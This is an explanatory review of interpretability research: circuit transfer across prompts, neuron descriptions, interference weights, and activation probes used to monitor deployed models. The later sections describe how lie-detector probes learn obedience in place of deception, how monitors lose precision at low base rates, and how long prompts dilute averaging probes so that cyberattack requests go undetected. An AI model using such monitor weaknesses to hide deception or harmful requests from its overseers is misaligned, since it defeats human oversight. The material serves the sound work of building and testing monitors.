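The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies varied different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also studied subject–verb agreement, but it kept one prompt format and varied how common the nouns were. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 0.54 to 0.84, about as much as circuits from repeated searches on one band, and they transferred well. The near-zero overlap in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* came from changing the template. The studies mostly used different models and search methods, but together they suggest that the wording of a sentence affects the circuit much more than how common its nouns are.

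The two papers' results on copying also agree. Rai and colleagues' repeated-sequence task, which transferred in all nine of their pairs, is the same kind of task as the word lists in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Transfer often failed on the indirect-object and box tasks, where the model has to keep track of who or what is where, so a general claim that circuits do or don't transfer would hide this difference between tasks.

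Overlap poorly predicts which circuits will transfer. Among Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median overlap was 0.45 when circuits transferred in neither direction, 0.55 when they transferred in one and 0.54 when they transferred in both. The word-list circuits in Pythia-1.4b had a lower overlap than any of these medians, yet most of their accuracy carried over. Sheng and Fu cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues that searched for dissimilar circuits and found several faithful ones for the same task. Still, circuits for the two groups of agreement templates barely overlapped, while those within each group were similar, which is a good reason to suspect two mechanisms. Confirming this would require running each group's circuits on the other group's sentences.

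A failed transfer does not prove that there are two mechanisms either. On the prompts with extra mentions of Mary, the original circuit no longer matched GPT-2 small, but the model was using the same heads with more inputs. A similar explanation could account for some of the one-way failures in Rai and colleagues' study, and would reconcile their results for indirect objects in GPT-2 small with the finding that all 26 heads carry over. Rai and colleagues tested fixed sets of connections on three-person sentences and other changes, whereas *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* found the same heads only after repeating the search.

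Differences in circuit size can also make transfer fail in only one direction. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words had 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words had 71.7% accuracy on rarer ones. This would probably count as one-way transfer by Rai and colleagues' definition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. Size does not explain Rai and colleagues' results, because all their circuits were the same size.

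The comparison also depends on how circuits are scored. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly measured whether a circuit gave the right answer, while Rai and colleagues measured how much of the model's logit difference it reproduced. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 2, the answer can stay the same while faithfulness drops sharply. Some of the disagreement between the studies might disappear if each used both scores.

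Conversely, the same components can take part in different computations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that a name mover head in the indirect object circuit can carry different signals in different templates while still copying a name. Finding the same heads across templates therefore doesn't show that the model selects the name in the same way each time.

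### From altered prompts to real data

Nearly all of these experiments used prompts that researchers constructed. Prompts with three people, passive sentences or eight boxes are harder than the originals, but they still have a fixed form and a single right answer. Failures on these prompts are a reason to expect failures on ordinary text, where sentences vary in all these ways at once, but they don't show how often those failures will occur, because that depends on how common each kind of case is.

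The box circuit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows how much this matters. Suppose that 90% of real cases resembled questions about the first object and 10% resembled questions about the eighth. If every case had equal weight, the average faithfulness would be

0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.27 ≈ 0.86

If the proportions were reversed, the average would be about 0.34, even though the circuit and its scores on the constructed prompts would be the same. The researcher would need a sample of real text to know which average to expect, and real text could also contain cases where the circuit does worse than on either kind of question.

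Real passages aren't labelled by template, so a researcher can't directly find one circuit for each kind. Rai and colleagues propose automatically grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping separated the two variants in each of the seven pairs whose circuits failed in both directions. The new circuits showed a clear division in four of the seven pairs, while circuits from random groups showed any division in only two. For the remaining pairs, the automatic groups weren't consistently better than random ones. The method may therefore find large differences in mechanism but miss smaller ones.

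In a transfer test, the researcher could form such groups from separate pages and use them only to break down the frozen circuit's results on the test pages.

### Copy suppression on web text

McDougall and colleagues' study of copy suppression is the clearest example of testing a mechanism on ordinary text. It examines head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, usually written L10H7. Wang and colleagues had called this head a negative name mover because it lowers the score of the correct name on the indirect object templates. That label accurately described the head's behavior on the templates but did little to explain why a model would learn such a head.

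The head's behaviour looked less strange on web text, where it lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to repeat. This hurts performance on the templates, because the repeated word happens to be the right answer, but it could prevent a mistake on a page where the model is about to repeat "bakery" for no good reason.

Using OpenWebText, McDougall and colleagues attribute 76.9% of the head's effect to copy suppression. This is a much broader test than running a circuit on another template, because it covers the head's behaviour across ordinary pages and not just on sentences about two people. The remaining 23.1% may come from other functions of the head, or from parts of copy suppression that their simplified version doesn't reproduce.

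Scoring a single head in this way is also easier than scoring a task circuit. McDougall and colleagues could measure the head's effect anywhere in a text, but testing the whole indirect object circuit requires finding sentences of a certain form and deciding which name is correct. This may be one reason such tests have stayed close to the templates.

A transfer test limited to names would have missed most of this. It could have confirmed the prediction that L10H7 lowers the scores of names on web pages without showing that the head does the same to other words.

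### Induction heads from random tokens to ordinary text

Induction heads continue a sequence that has appeared before. In the sequence A B C D … A B C, a head in an earlier layer attends from D to the previous token and stores at D's position the information that C came before it. At the second C, the induction head uses this information to attend to D and raises D's score. The mechanism needs at least two heads in different layers.

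Researchers often use repeated random tokens to find heads that copy from earlier in the context. Only the earlier copy predicts the next token in such a sequence, so a model that continues the repetition correctly must have used it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies the same idea to lists of whole words. Most of the heads that attended from the last position to the target belonged to the part of the circuit that all the frequency bands shared, including all 25 in Pythia-1.4b.

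Even on this simple test, the results depend on the choice of tokens. Pythia-70m's accuracy was 30.1% with rarer words and 67.0% with the most common ones, while the larger models reached at least 92.9% in every frequency band. Tokens drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary are mostly rare, so a random-token test could make a small model seem worse at copying than it is on ordinary text.

Ordinary text contains clues to the next word besides repetition. After "New York" has appeared once in an article, a model may complete a second "New" with "York" by copying the earlier phrase, or because the two words usually go together. Removing the induction heads might then have little effect on the prediction even if they were active. The same applies to the positions that Xu selected in OpenWebText, where copying was possible but not necessary.

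A head can also keep its attention pattern while serving a different function. GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit contains induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one, as they would on random tokens. But according to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the circuit uses their output to signal that John's name is a repeat and where it first occurred, not to predict the word that followed. A researcher who checked only where the heads attend would conclude that the finding had transferred, and would miss that the heads now help the model avoid predicting "John".

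*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Mahaut and Franzon (2025), who found that models can repeat text in similar ways through different internal computations. A repetition on a web page therefore doesn't show that induction heads are responsible. To test whether they are, a researcher could edit the earlier occurrence of the text and patch the heads' activations, as in the experiment that replaced "Priya" with "Laura".

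## Neurons and features described from selected or generated examples

GPT-2 small's head L10H7 looked like a "negative name mover" on template sentences, but on web text it turned out to suppress repeated words of all kinds. Researchers similarly label much smaller units, such as features or neurons (the individual units inside a model's MLP layers), from a handful of examples, and those labels can fail for the same reason.

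Researchers usually describe a unit and test the description in three steps. They first collect the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, or generate such inputs by optimising an image or asking a language model to write text. A person or a language model then names what the inputs have in common. Finally, someone given only this description predicts how the unit will respond to new inputs, and the researchers compare the predictions with its actual activity. If the new inputs are real data, the last step is an expected transfer test of the description.

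### The cat and car neuron

The best-known disputed description is of a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took this as evidence that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron has several unrelated functions. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original research and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the evidence for polysemanticity. He thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline that cats and cars share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes reduce its activity.

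Both descriptions fit the pictures that researchers had been looking at for years. They differ on pictures of flames and foxes, so researchers could not have chosen between them by looking at more cats and cars.

A description can also become too flexible. Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons picking up related features during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense afterwards, but a researcher who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would be unlikely to predict "do it yourself". Neel Nanda objected that Cammarata's essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

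Some surprising examples allow a proper check. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata describing a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words. The decoded text could easily have been something else, so this is stronger evidence for the description than a theme found among the examples would have been.

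### How the choice of examples affects the description

Inputs that activate a unit most strongly are unusual by definition. Cammarata mentions a neuron that activates most strongly on inputs about the Titanic, and more weakly on ones about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. "The Titanic" describes only the strongest activations well. Cammarata acknowledges that any count of neurons with a single function therefore depends on how far down the range of activations the researcher looks.

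The tool can mislead, because it judged the same neuron's activations from the preceding text alone. Some of them seemed unrelated to the ship, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat".

A description based on real data may still fail to transfer if the data all comes from one dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the same unit of the language model BERT seemed to encode different concepts in different datasets. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite this result as one reason researchers abandoned neurons for learned features.

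Suppose a neuron responds to lists of measured quantities. A researcher who looked at its strongest examples in a collection of recipes would see only ingredients and call it a cooking neuron, while one who used laboratory protocols would call it a chemistry neuron. Each description would pass a test on new text from the same collection, because that text would also lack the other kind of list. The cooking description would fail only when tested on the protocols, so researchers should write a description from one source and test it on another.

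### Goodfire's case for neurons

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. By its most generous measure, the project could interpret about 1.7% of them, which gave researchers good reason to doubt that neurons could be interpreted. In a 2026 essay, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

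As Mowshowitz points out, the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The models, tools and standards for success all differ. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL again. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so almost all the uncertainty comes from what counts as one main meaning.

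Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions more directly. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its MLP layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways.

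In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages where the neuron fired from random text. On real data, the reliability of its predictions also depends on how often the neuron fires. If the neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, then out of 100,000 passages it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. The flags would be much more reliable if nearly all its mistakes were missed firings, so the two error rates need to be reported separately. Random text is also an easy contrast, because most of it has nothing to do with the description. For the Titanic neuron, passages about other shipwrecks would be a harder contrast.

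The simulation test is stricter. A model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the test measures how much these predictions repair the damage from ablating the neuron. They recovered 73% of what could be restored. Unlike detection, this score accounts for how much each firing matters to the model, but it applies only to strong activations.

In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that passes this test must name something that drives the neuron, but it may omit other things that do. For example, if the invented neuron for measured quantities fired very strongly on an elaborate list of ingredients, the description "cooking" would pass without mentioning laboratories. The generated text also goes beyond the range of the corpus, so the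 neuron's response to it may be a poor guide to its ordinary activity.

Tigges and colleagues address the worry about weak activations. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on loss, describing those may be enough for most purposes. But a small average rise can hide a large rise on a few tokens. If every token started with the same loss, a 2.9% rise could mean no change on 99% of tokens and a 290% rise on the remaining 1%.

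### The dispute over the dataset

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post published four days after Goodfire's paper, asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used and argues that a theory should be judged by its predictions in new situations. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate problems nobody has seen yet, so success on familiar text counts for less. The post proposes further tests on five kinds of text: patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, odd token sequences known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and similar documents that receive special emphasis in training, and jailbreaks.

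The post contains no measurements, so it gives a reason to run the tests but no evidence of how they would turn out. A failure would also mean different things for different kinds of text among the five. System prompts and jailbreaks occur in the logs of deployed models, so a description that failed on them would be of little use to someone monitoring for misuse. Gibberish is mostly a synthetic input, so a description could fail on it and still hold wherever people use the model. For each kind, the researcher could keep Goodfire's descriptions unchanged and repeat the detection test, choosing passages by their content rather than by the neurons' activations.

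Two weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported tests of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Even with an accurate description of every neuron, a full account of one prediction in the largest model could involve a few hundred thousand neurons.

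Goodfire's own figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts chosen by the router, and they left intact an additional expert that processes every token. If that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai's calculation. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

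The study's most relevant result for transfer is that expert neurons looked unusually selective only when inneratom-ai measured them on the tokens that the router sends them. A neuron counts as selective here if its strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers replaced the router's grouping with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar data points. A neuron that receives only a narrow range of tokens has few different ones to respond to, whatever it computes.

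*The Expert Strikes Back* tested twelve models and found that individual units in mixture-of-experts models tend to respond to one concept at a time, more so when the model uses fewer experts at once. Part of that may come from how the model sorts tokens among its experts. This explanation may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai had not yet run the k-means check on it.

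How much the router's sorting matters depends on the claim. The router also sorts tokens in ordinary use, so a description that holds on the tokens an expert receives can be good enough for monitoring the model. But it doesn't show that the neuron itself has a narrow function. If the router handled a new kind of text differently, the neuron could receive tokens it had rarely received before, and the description might no longer fit.

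Nanda also worries that a researcher may understand part of what a neuron does but miss something important, especially when neurons act in combination. Looking at more examples of the same kind doesn't rule this out.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Describing a neuron by the inputs that activate it leaves out its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to that output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on when the neuron activates did not mention John.

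In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Some neurons could still need two descriptions, because a neuron could add one concept in legal text and another in poetry without ever adding both together.

Whether such descriptions are good enough also depends on what they are used for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the neurons the same researchers selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

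### Connections that hardly matter on real text

Some large weights in a model have almost no effect on real text, or make the model slightly worse. So a unit's function read from the weights may not hold on real text, even though this method seems to avoid choosing examples because the weights are the same for every input.

The cause is superposition, because when features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. Suppose a network has to copy three features through a two-dimensional space. It can represent them as arrows of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees. Each feature then connects to its own copy with a strength of 1 and to each of the other copies with a strength of cos 120° = −0.5. Copying doesn't require these negative connections. They do no harm if only one feature is active and the network sets negative outputs to zero, but if two features are active together, each copy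 comes out at 0.5 instead of 1.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights and study them in small networks of this type in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained the same network twice from different random starting points. The weights that the task required were positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, the two kinds overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not have separated them. They describe the note as very preliminary.

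In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) later looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they trained on ordinary text and code. They also trained a transcoder, a small network that reproduces the MLP layer's output using a dictionary of features, and multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This produced about 331 million "virtual weights", each giving the direct effect of one unit on another.

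The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Describing the token's function by its largest weight would therefore produce a description that makes no sense.

To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured what they call helpfulness: the average change in loss when they ablate one virtual weight. For a weight that adds an amount w to the score of one possible next token, the change at each position is

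ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−w))) + w if that token is correct

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−w))) if it is not

where p is the probability the model gives the token before the ablation. With positive w, the second expression is always negative, so removing the weight lowers the loss. Because "utions" is never correct after "IN", the weight towards it can only do harm.

A weight's size is a poor guide to its effect on the loss, as some invented numbers show. Ablating a weight of 1 towards a token that has a probability of 0.3 and is correct 30% of the time raises the loss by about 0.09 on average. Ablating a weight of 3 towards a token that has a probability of one in a million and is never correct lowers the loss by about 0.00000095. The larger weight has an effect nearly 100,000 times smaller because other parts of the model have already made its token very unlikely.

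Measuring helpfulness for every virtual weight would take too much computation, since a single weight often helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens. For all 331 million they calculated a cheaper score, effectiveness, which estimates how far a weight moves the model's output probabilities in either direction. For weights that act directly on the output, it is

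½ w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is how active the source is. On this score, the weight towards "utions" came out about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals.

Large weights were misleading for some features but not for others. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful. A feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and those weights were ineffective or harmful. A researcher could not tell from the weights alone which feature they could read directly.

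Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss on held-out text by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. But nearly half the sampled weights had a positive average helpfulness, so tens of millions of connections would remain to be interpreted even in this tiny model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would help more than better filtering.

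The study confirms on ordinary text that interference weights, first shown in toy models, also occur in a trained language model. In the toy version, researchers could check each weight against a known circuit. Without one for the language model, they have to judge each weight by its effect on the loss, which depends on the text. The same weight could count as helpful in a corpus where "utions" often followed "IN".

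A connection can therefore be called interference only for the distribution of inputs on which it was tested. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a network fail. If so, a connection that hardly matters across a billion tokens of ordinary text could matter a great deal on a prompt written to exploit it. They think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying whether a model is safe, but say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

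## Probes and steering vectors built from constructed datasets

Researchers build a probe for a concept they chose in advance, using examples with and without it, whereas a neuron is part of the model before anyone labels it. Developers use probes to monitor deployed models because a probe takes almost no extra compute once the model has computed its activations. Real examples of what they want to catch are scarce, so the training data is almost always synthetic, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). A monitor trained on synthetic data is useful only if it transfers to real conversations.

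### What a probe learns from a contrast

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a weight and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

Training adjusts w and b until the positive examples score high and the negative ones low. The labels are its only information about the concept. If all the risky requests in the training set concern medicine and all the harmless ones concern cooking, a detector of medical topics will separate them perfectly. Length, format and the style of the model that wrote the examples can also predict the label.

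In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe for conversations that might lead to significant harm. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages about each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial". The finished probe still relied on some word cues. It flagged a message from someone who had used emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

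Linear probes are especially prone to learning such cues when the cue has a large effect on the activations. Suppose the target concept moves the activations by 1 unit in one direction, and a difference in writing style that always accompanies it moves them by 5 units in another. Among all the weights that separate the examples, standard training favours those with the smallest sum of squares. To add 1 to the score, the concept needs a weight of 1, while the style needs only 0.2, whose square is 25 times smaller. The smallest sum of squares that gives a score of 1 comes from a weight of 1/26 on the concept and 5/26 on the style, so the style supplies 25/26 of the score, or 96%.

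Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse this preference and propose a remedy that needs no extra labels. Whitening transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In their simulation, a misleading cue five times as strong as the true one agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. Whitening made the probe's test accuracy nearly perfect when there were fewer noise dimensions than training examples, and helped considerably when there were more.

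The remedy relies on the 10% of examples in which the cue and the label disagree. In the writing-style example they never disagree, so whitening would not change the weights. Data from a template can easily have the same problem, so the researcher has to add examples in which the cue and the label disagree.

### Lie detectors that track obedience

Several lie detectors are built from pairs in which the same true statement follows an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The topic and wording match, so the probe can't use them to tell the two examples apart. But a true statement disobeys the instruction to be dishonest, so the example labelled dishonest is also the disobedient one, and a probe can learn to detect either dishonesty or disobedience.

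von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt lie and deception probes from earlier research, including several by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), to find out what they had learned. They gave three language models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, with about 100 yes-or-no questions for each. For every question they collected a false answer from the persona and a true one from the ordinary assistant.

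In the easiest comparison, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising persona prompts. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. A typical question in a separate test of obedience asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the incorrect one in square brackets, so only the incorrect answer follows the formatting instruction.

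The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B as AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

| Contrast in the training data | Answers after different prompts | Answers after the same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
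| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be truthful or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

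The probe in the first row, which uses a training set from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, fell from 0.862 to 0.438 on the same answers once the prompt no longer revealed the label. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt barely fell, because the prompt could not help it predict the label during training. Yet in the obedience test, this second probe ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one in about 97% of pairs, even though its training set, with 129,776 responses, was the largest that von Klinski and colleagues compared.

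The last row is the paper's own probe. Its training set adds questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, and includes both the true and the false answer to each, labelled by whether they are true. In these examples, the obedient answer is the false one. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since the training data was designed to separate obedience from truth. The 0.976 is better evidence because the training data contained no such personas.

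These results depend on the researchers' definition of a lie, which covers any statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, even when the model has been asked to play a role. A developer who wants to catch deliberate deception might prefer a probe that ignores role-play, and for that purpose a low score with the persona prompt would not be a failure. The drop in score between the two persona columns is harder to justify this way, because the answers are the same in both.

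*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a related weakness in its own set of 1,000 factual questions. It contrasts honest and deliberately false answers produced by changing only the system prompt, so a probe can learn any difference in style that the prompt causes. Researchers can avoid this by placing a true and a false answer after the same prompt, as two of the training sets in the table do, so the paper overstates the problem when it calls it an inherent limitation of all contrastive deception datasets.

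Other tests have given better results. McKenzie and colleagues cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for evidence that probes reliably detect deception across diverse datasets. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on simple true and false statements, tested them on ten richer sets of the model's own responses, and concluded that they detect intent rather than particular content. If a prompt tells the model to deceive, however, it can be hard to tell intent from obedience. The scores also depend on how the probe is chosen. The study picked its best all-round probe using 50 labelled samples from each of three test datasets, and also reported whichever probe did best on each dataset. Someone with a new dataset couldn't choose a probe the second way, so those scores are an upper limit on what to expect.

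All the tests in this group used constructed scenarios. They can rule out a probe that depends on the prompt, but a good score doesn't show that the probe detects real deception, and the scenarios may still contain unknown cues. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on obedience and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

### From generated messages to real conversations

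The high-stakes probe is a clearer case of successful transfer. McKenzie and colleagues trained it on activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, using only messages that GPT-4o had written. They tested it on six outside datasets. Five contained natural text, including chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions and doctor-patient dialogues, and the sixth contained synthetic tool-use conversations.

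The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on these datasets, comparable to medium-sized language models prompted or finetuned for the same task, and used about a millionth of the computation. Cues such as "emergency" evidently didn't dominate the probes' scores on ordinary text.

However, the test was easier than deployment would be. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those rated 4 to 7, but real traffic includes these borderline conversations. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. This is less worrying because human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

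A developer would also have to choose a score above which the probe raises an alarm. With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations caused false alarms, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. AUROC covers every threshold, but a monitor for mostly harmless traffic needs a strict one, where this probe was much weaker.

### When one input in a thousand is positive

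McKenzie and colleagues balanced each test set so that half the conversations were high-stakes. Such conversations may be much rarer in real traffic, and most alarms can then be false, as with the judge's flags for a neuron that rarely fires. The table shows what would happen with 100,000 inputs if a better probe caught 95% of positive inputs and raised false alarms on 1% of negative ones.

| | Balanced test set | One positive in 1,000 |
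|---|---|---|
| Positive inputs | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 47,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 500 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99.0% | 8.7% |

The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. If π is the share of inputs that are positive, t the share of positives that the probe catches and f its false alarm rate, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Both columns use the same probe, with the same t and f, and differ only in π. If one input in 1,000 were positive, a probe that caught 43% of positives at the same false alarm rate would have a precision of 4.1%.

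For half the alarms to be correct at that base rate, a probe that catches 95% of positives would need a false alarm rate of about 0.095%. If a probe raises no false alarms on n negative inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To confirm a rate of 0.095%, the developer would therefore need roughly 3,200 negative inputs without a false alarm. The smallest test set for the high-stakes probe has 86 dialogues, half of them low-stakes, so one false alarm there means a rate of 2.3%.

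Negative inputs are easy to find in real traffic. The developer can estimate the probe's false alarm rate by running it on unlabelled conversations and counting the alarms, but some of the alarms will be correct. If one conversation in 1,000 is positive, a probe that catches 95% of positives and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise an alarm on about 0.195% of conversations. Treating every alarm as false would nearly double the estimated rate, so someone has to read the flagged conversations.

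Whether 8.7% is good enough depends on what an alarm does. It would be intolerable if every alarm blocked a user. If alarms only send conversations to a slower and more accurate check, the probe in the table would send 1,094 of the 100,000 inputs, about 1.1%. McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the cases nearest the middle of the probe's scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. This generally worked better than a probe or a language model alone, except with the strongest language model they tried.

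### When real inputs are much longer

A probe can also fail because real inputs differ in form from the ones it was trained on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs: attack prompts curated by security experts, harmless security questions, constructed conversations and real traffic from a Google product.

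The long test inputs were other requests surrounded by code from public repositories. The harmless prompts began as real coding queries and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares several designs.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average (an attention probe) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
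| Highest token score from each of 20 detectors | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Averaging token scores fails when a harmful request is a small part of a long prompt. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is (1,000 − 400) / 500 = 1.2, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

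Taking the highest score instead tends to cause false alarms, because among hundreds of thousands of tokens, at least one harmless token is likely to score high by chance. The design in the third row caught every long attack but flagged more than four fifths of the harmless prompts. It would still have passed with a perfect score if the researchers had predicted only how many attacks it would miss.

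A probe combining the two ideas solved most of the problem without training on long inputs. It takes weighted averages over ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. Training the attention probe on long inputs worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect attacks in long prompts. The original attention probe transferred poorly because of how it combined tokens, so its failure was not evidence that the model represented attacks differently in long prompts.

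Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 10 times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The validation data they used for this included ordinary traffic without coding. They then tested the probes on coding traffic, where the ten-token probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a short attack, about 12% of that probe's alarms would be correct.

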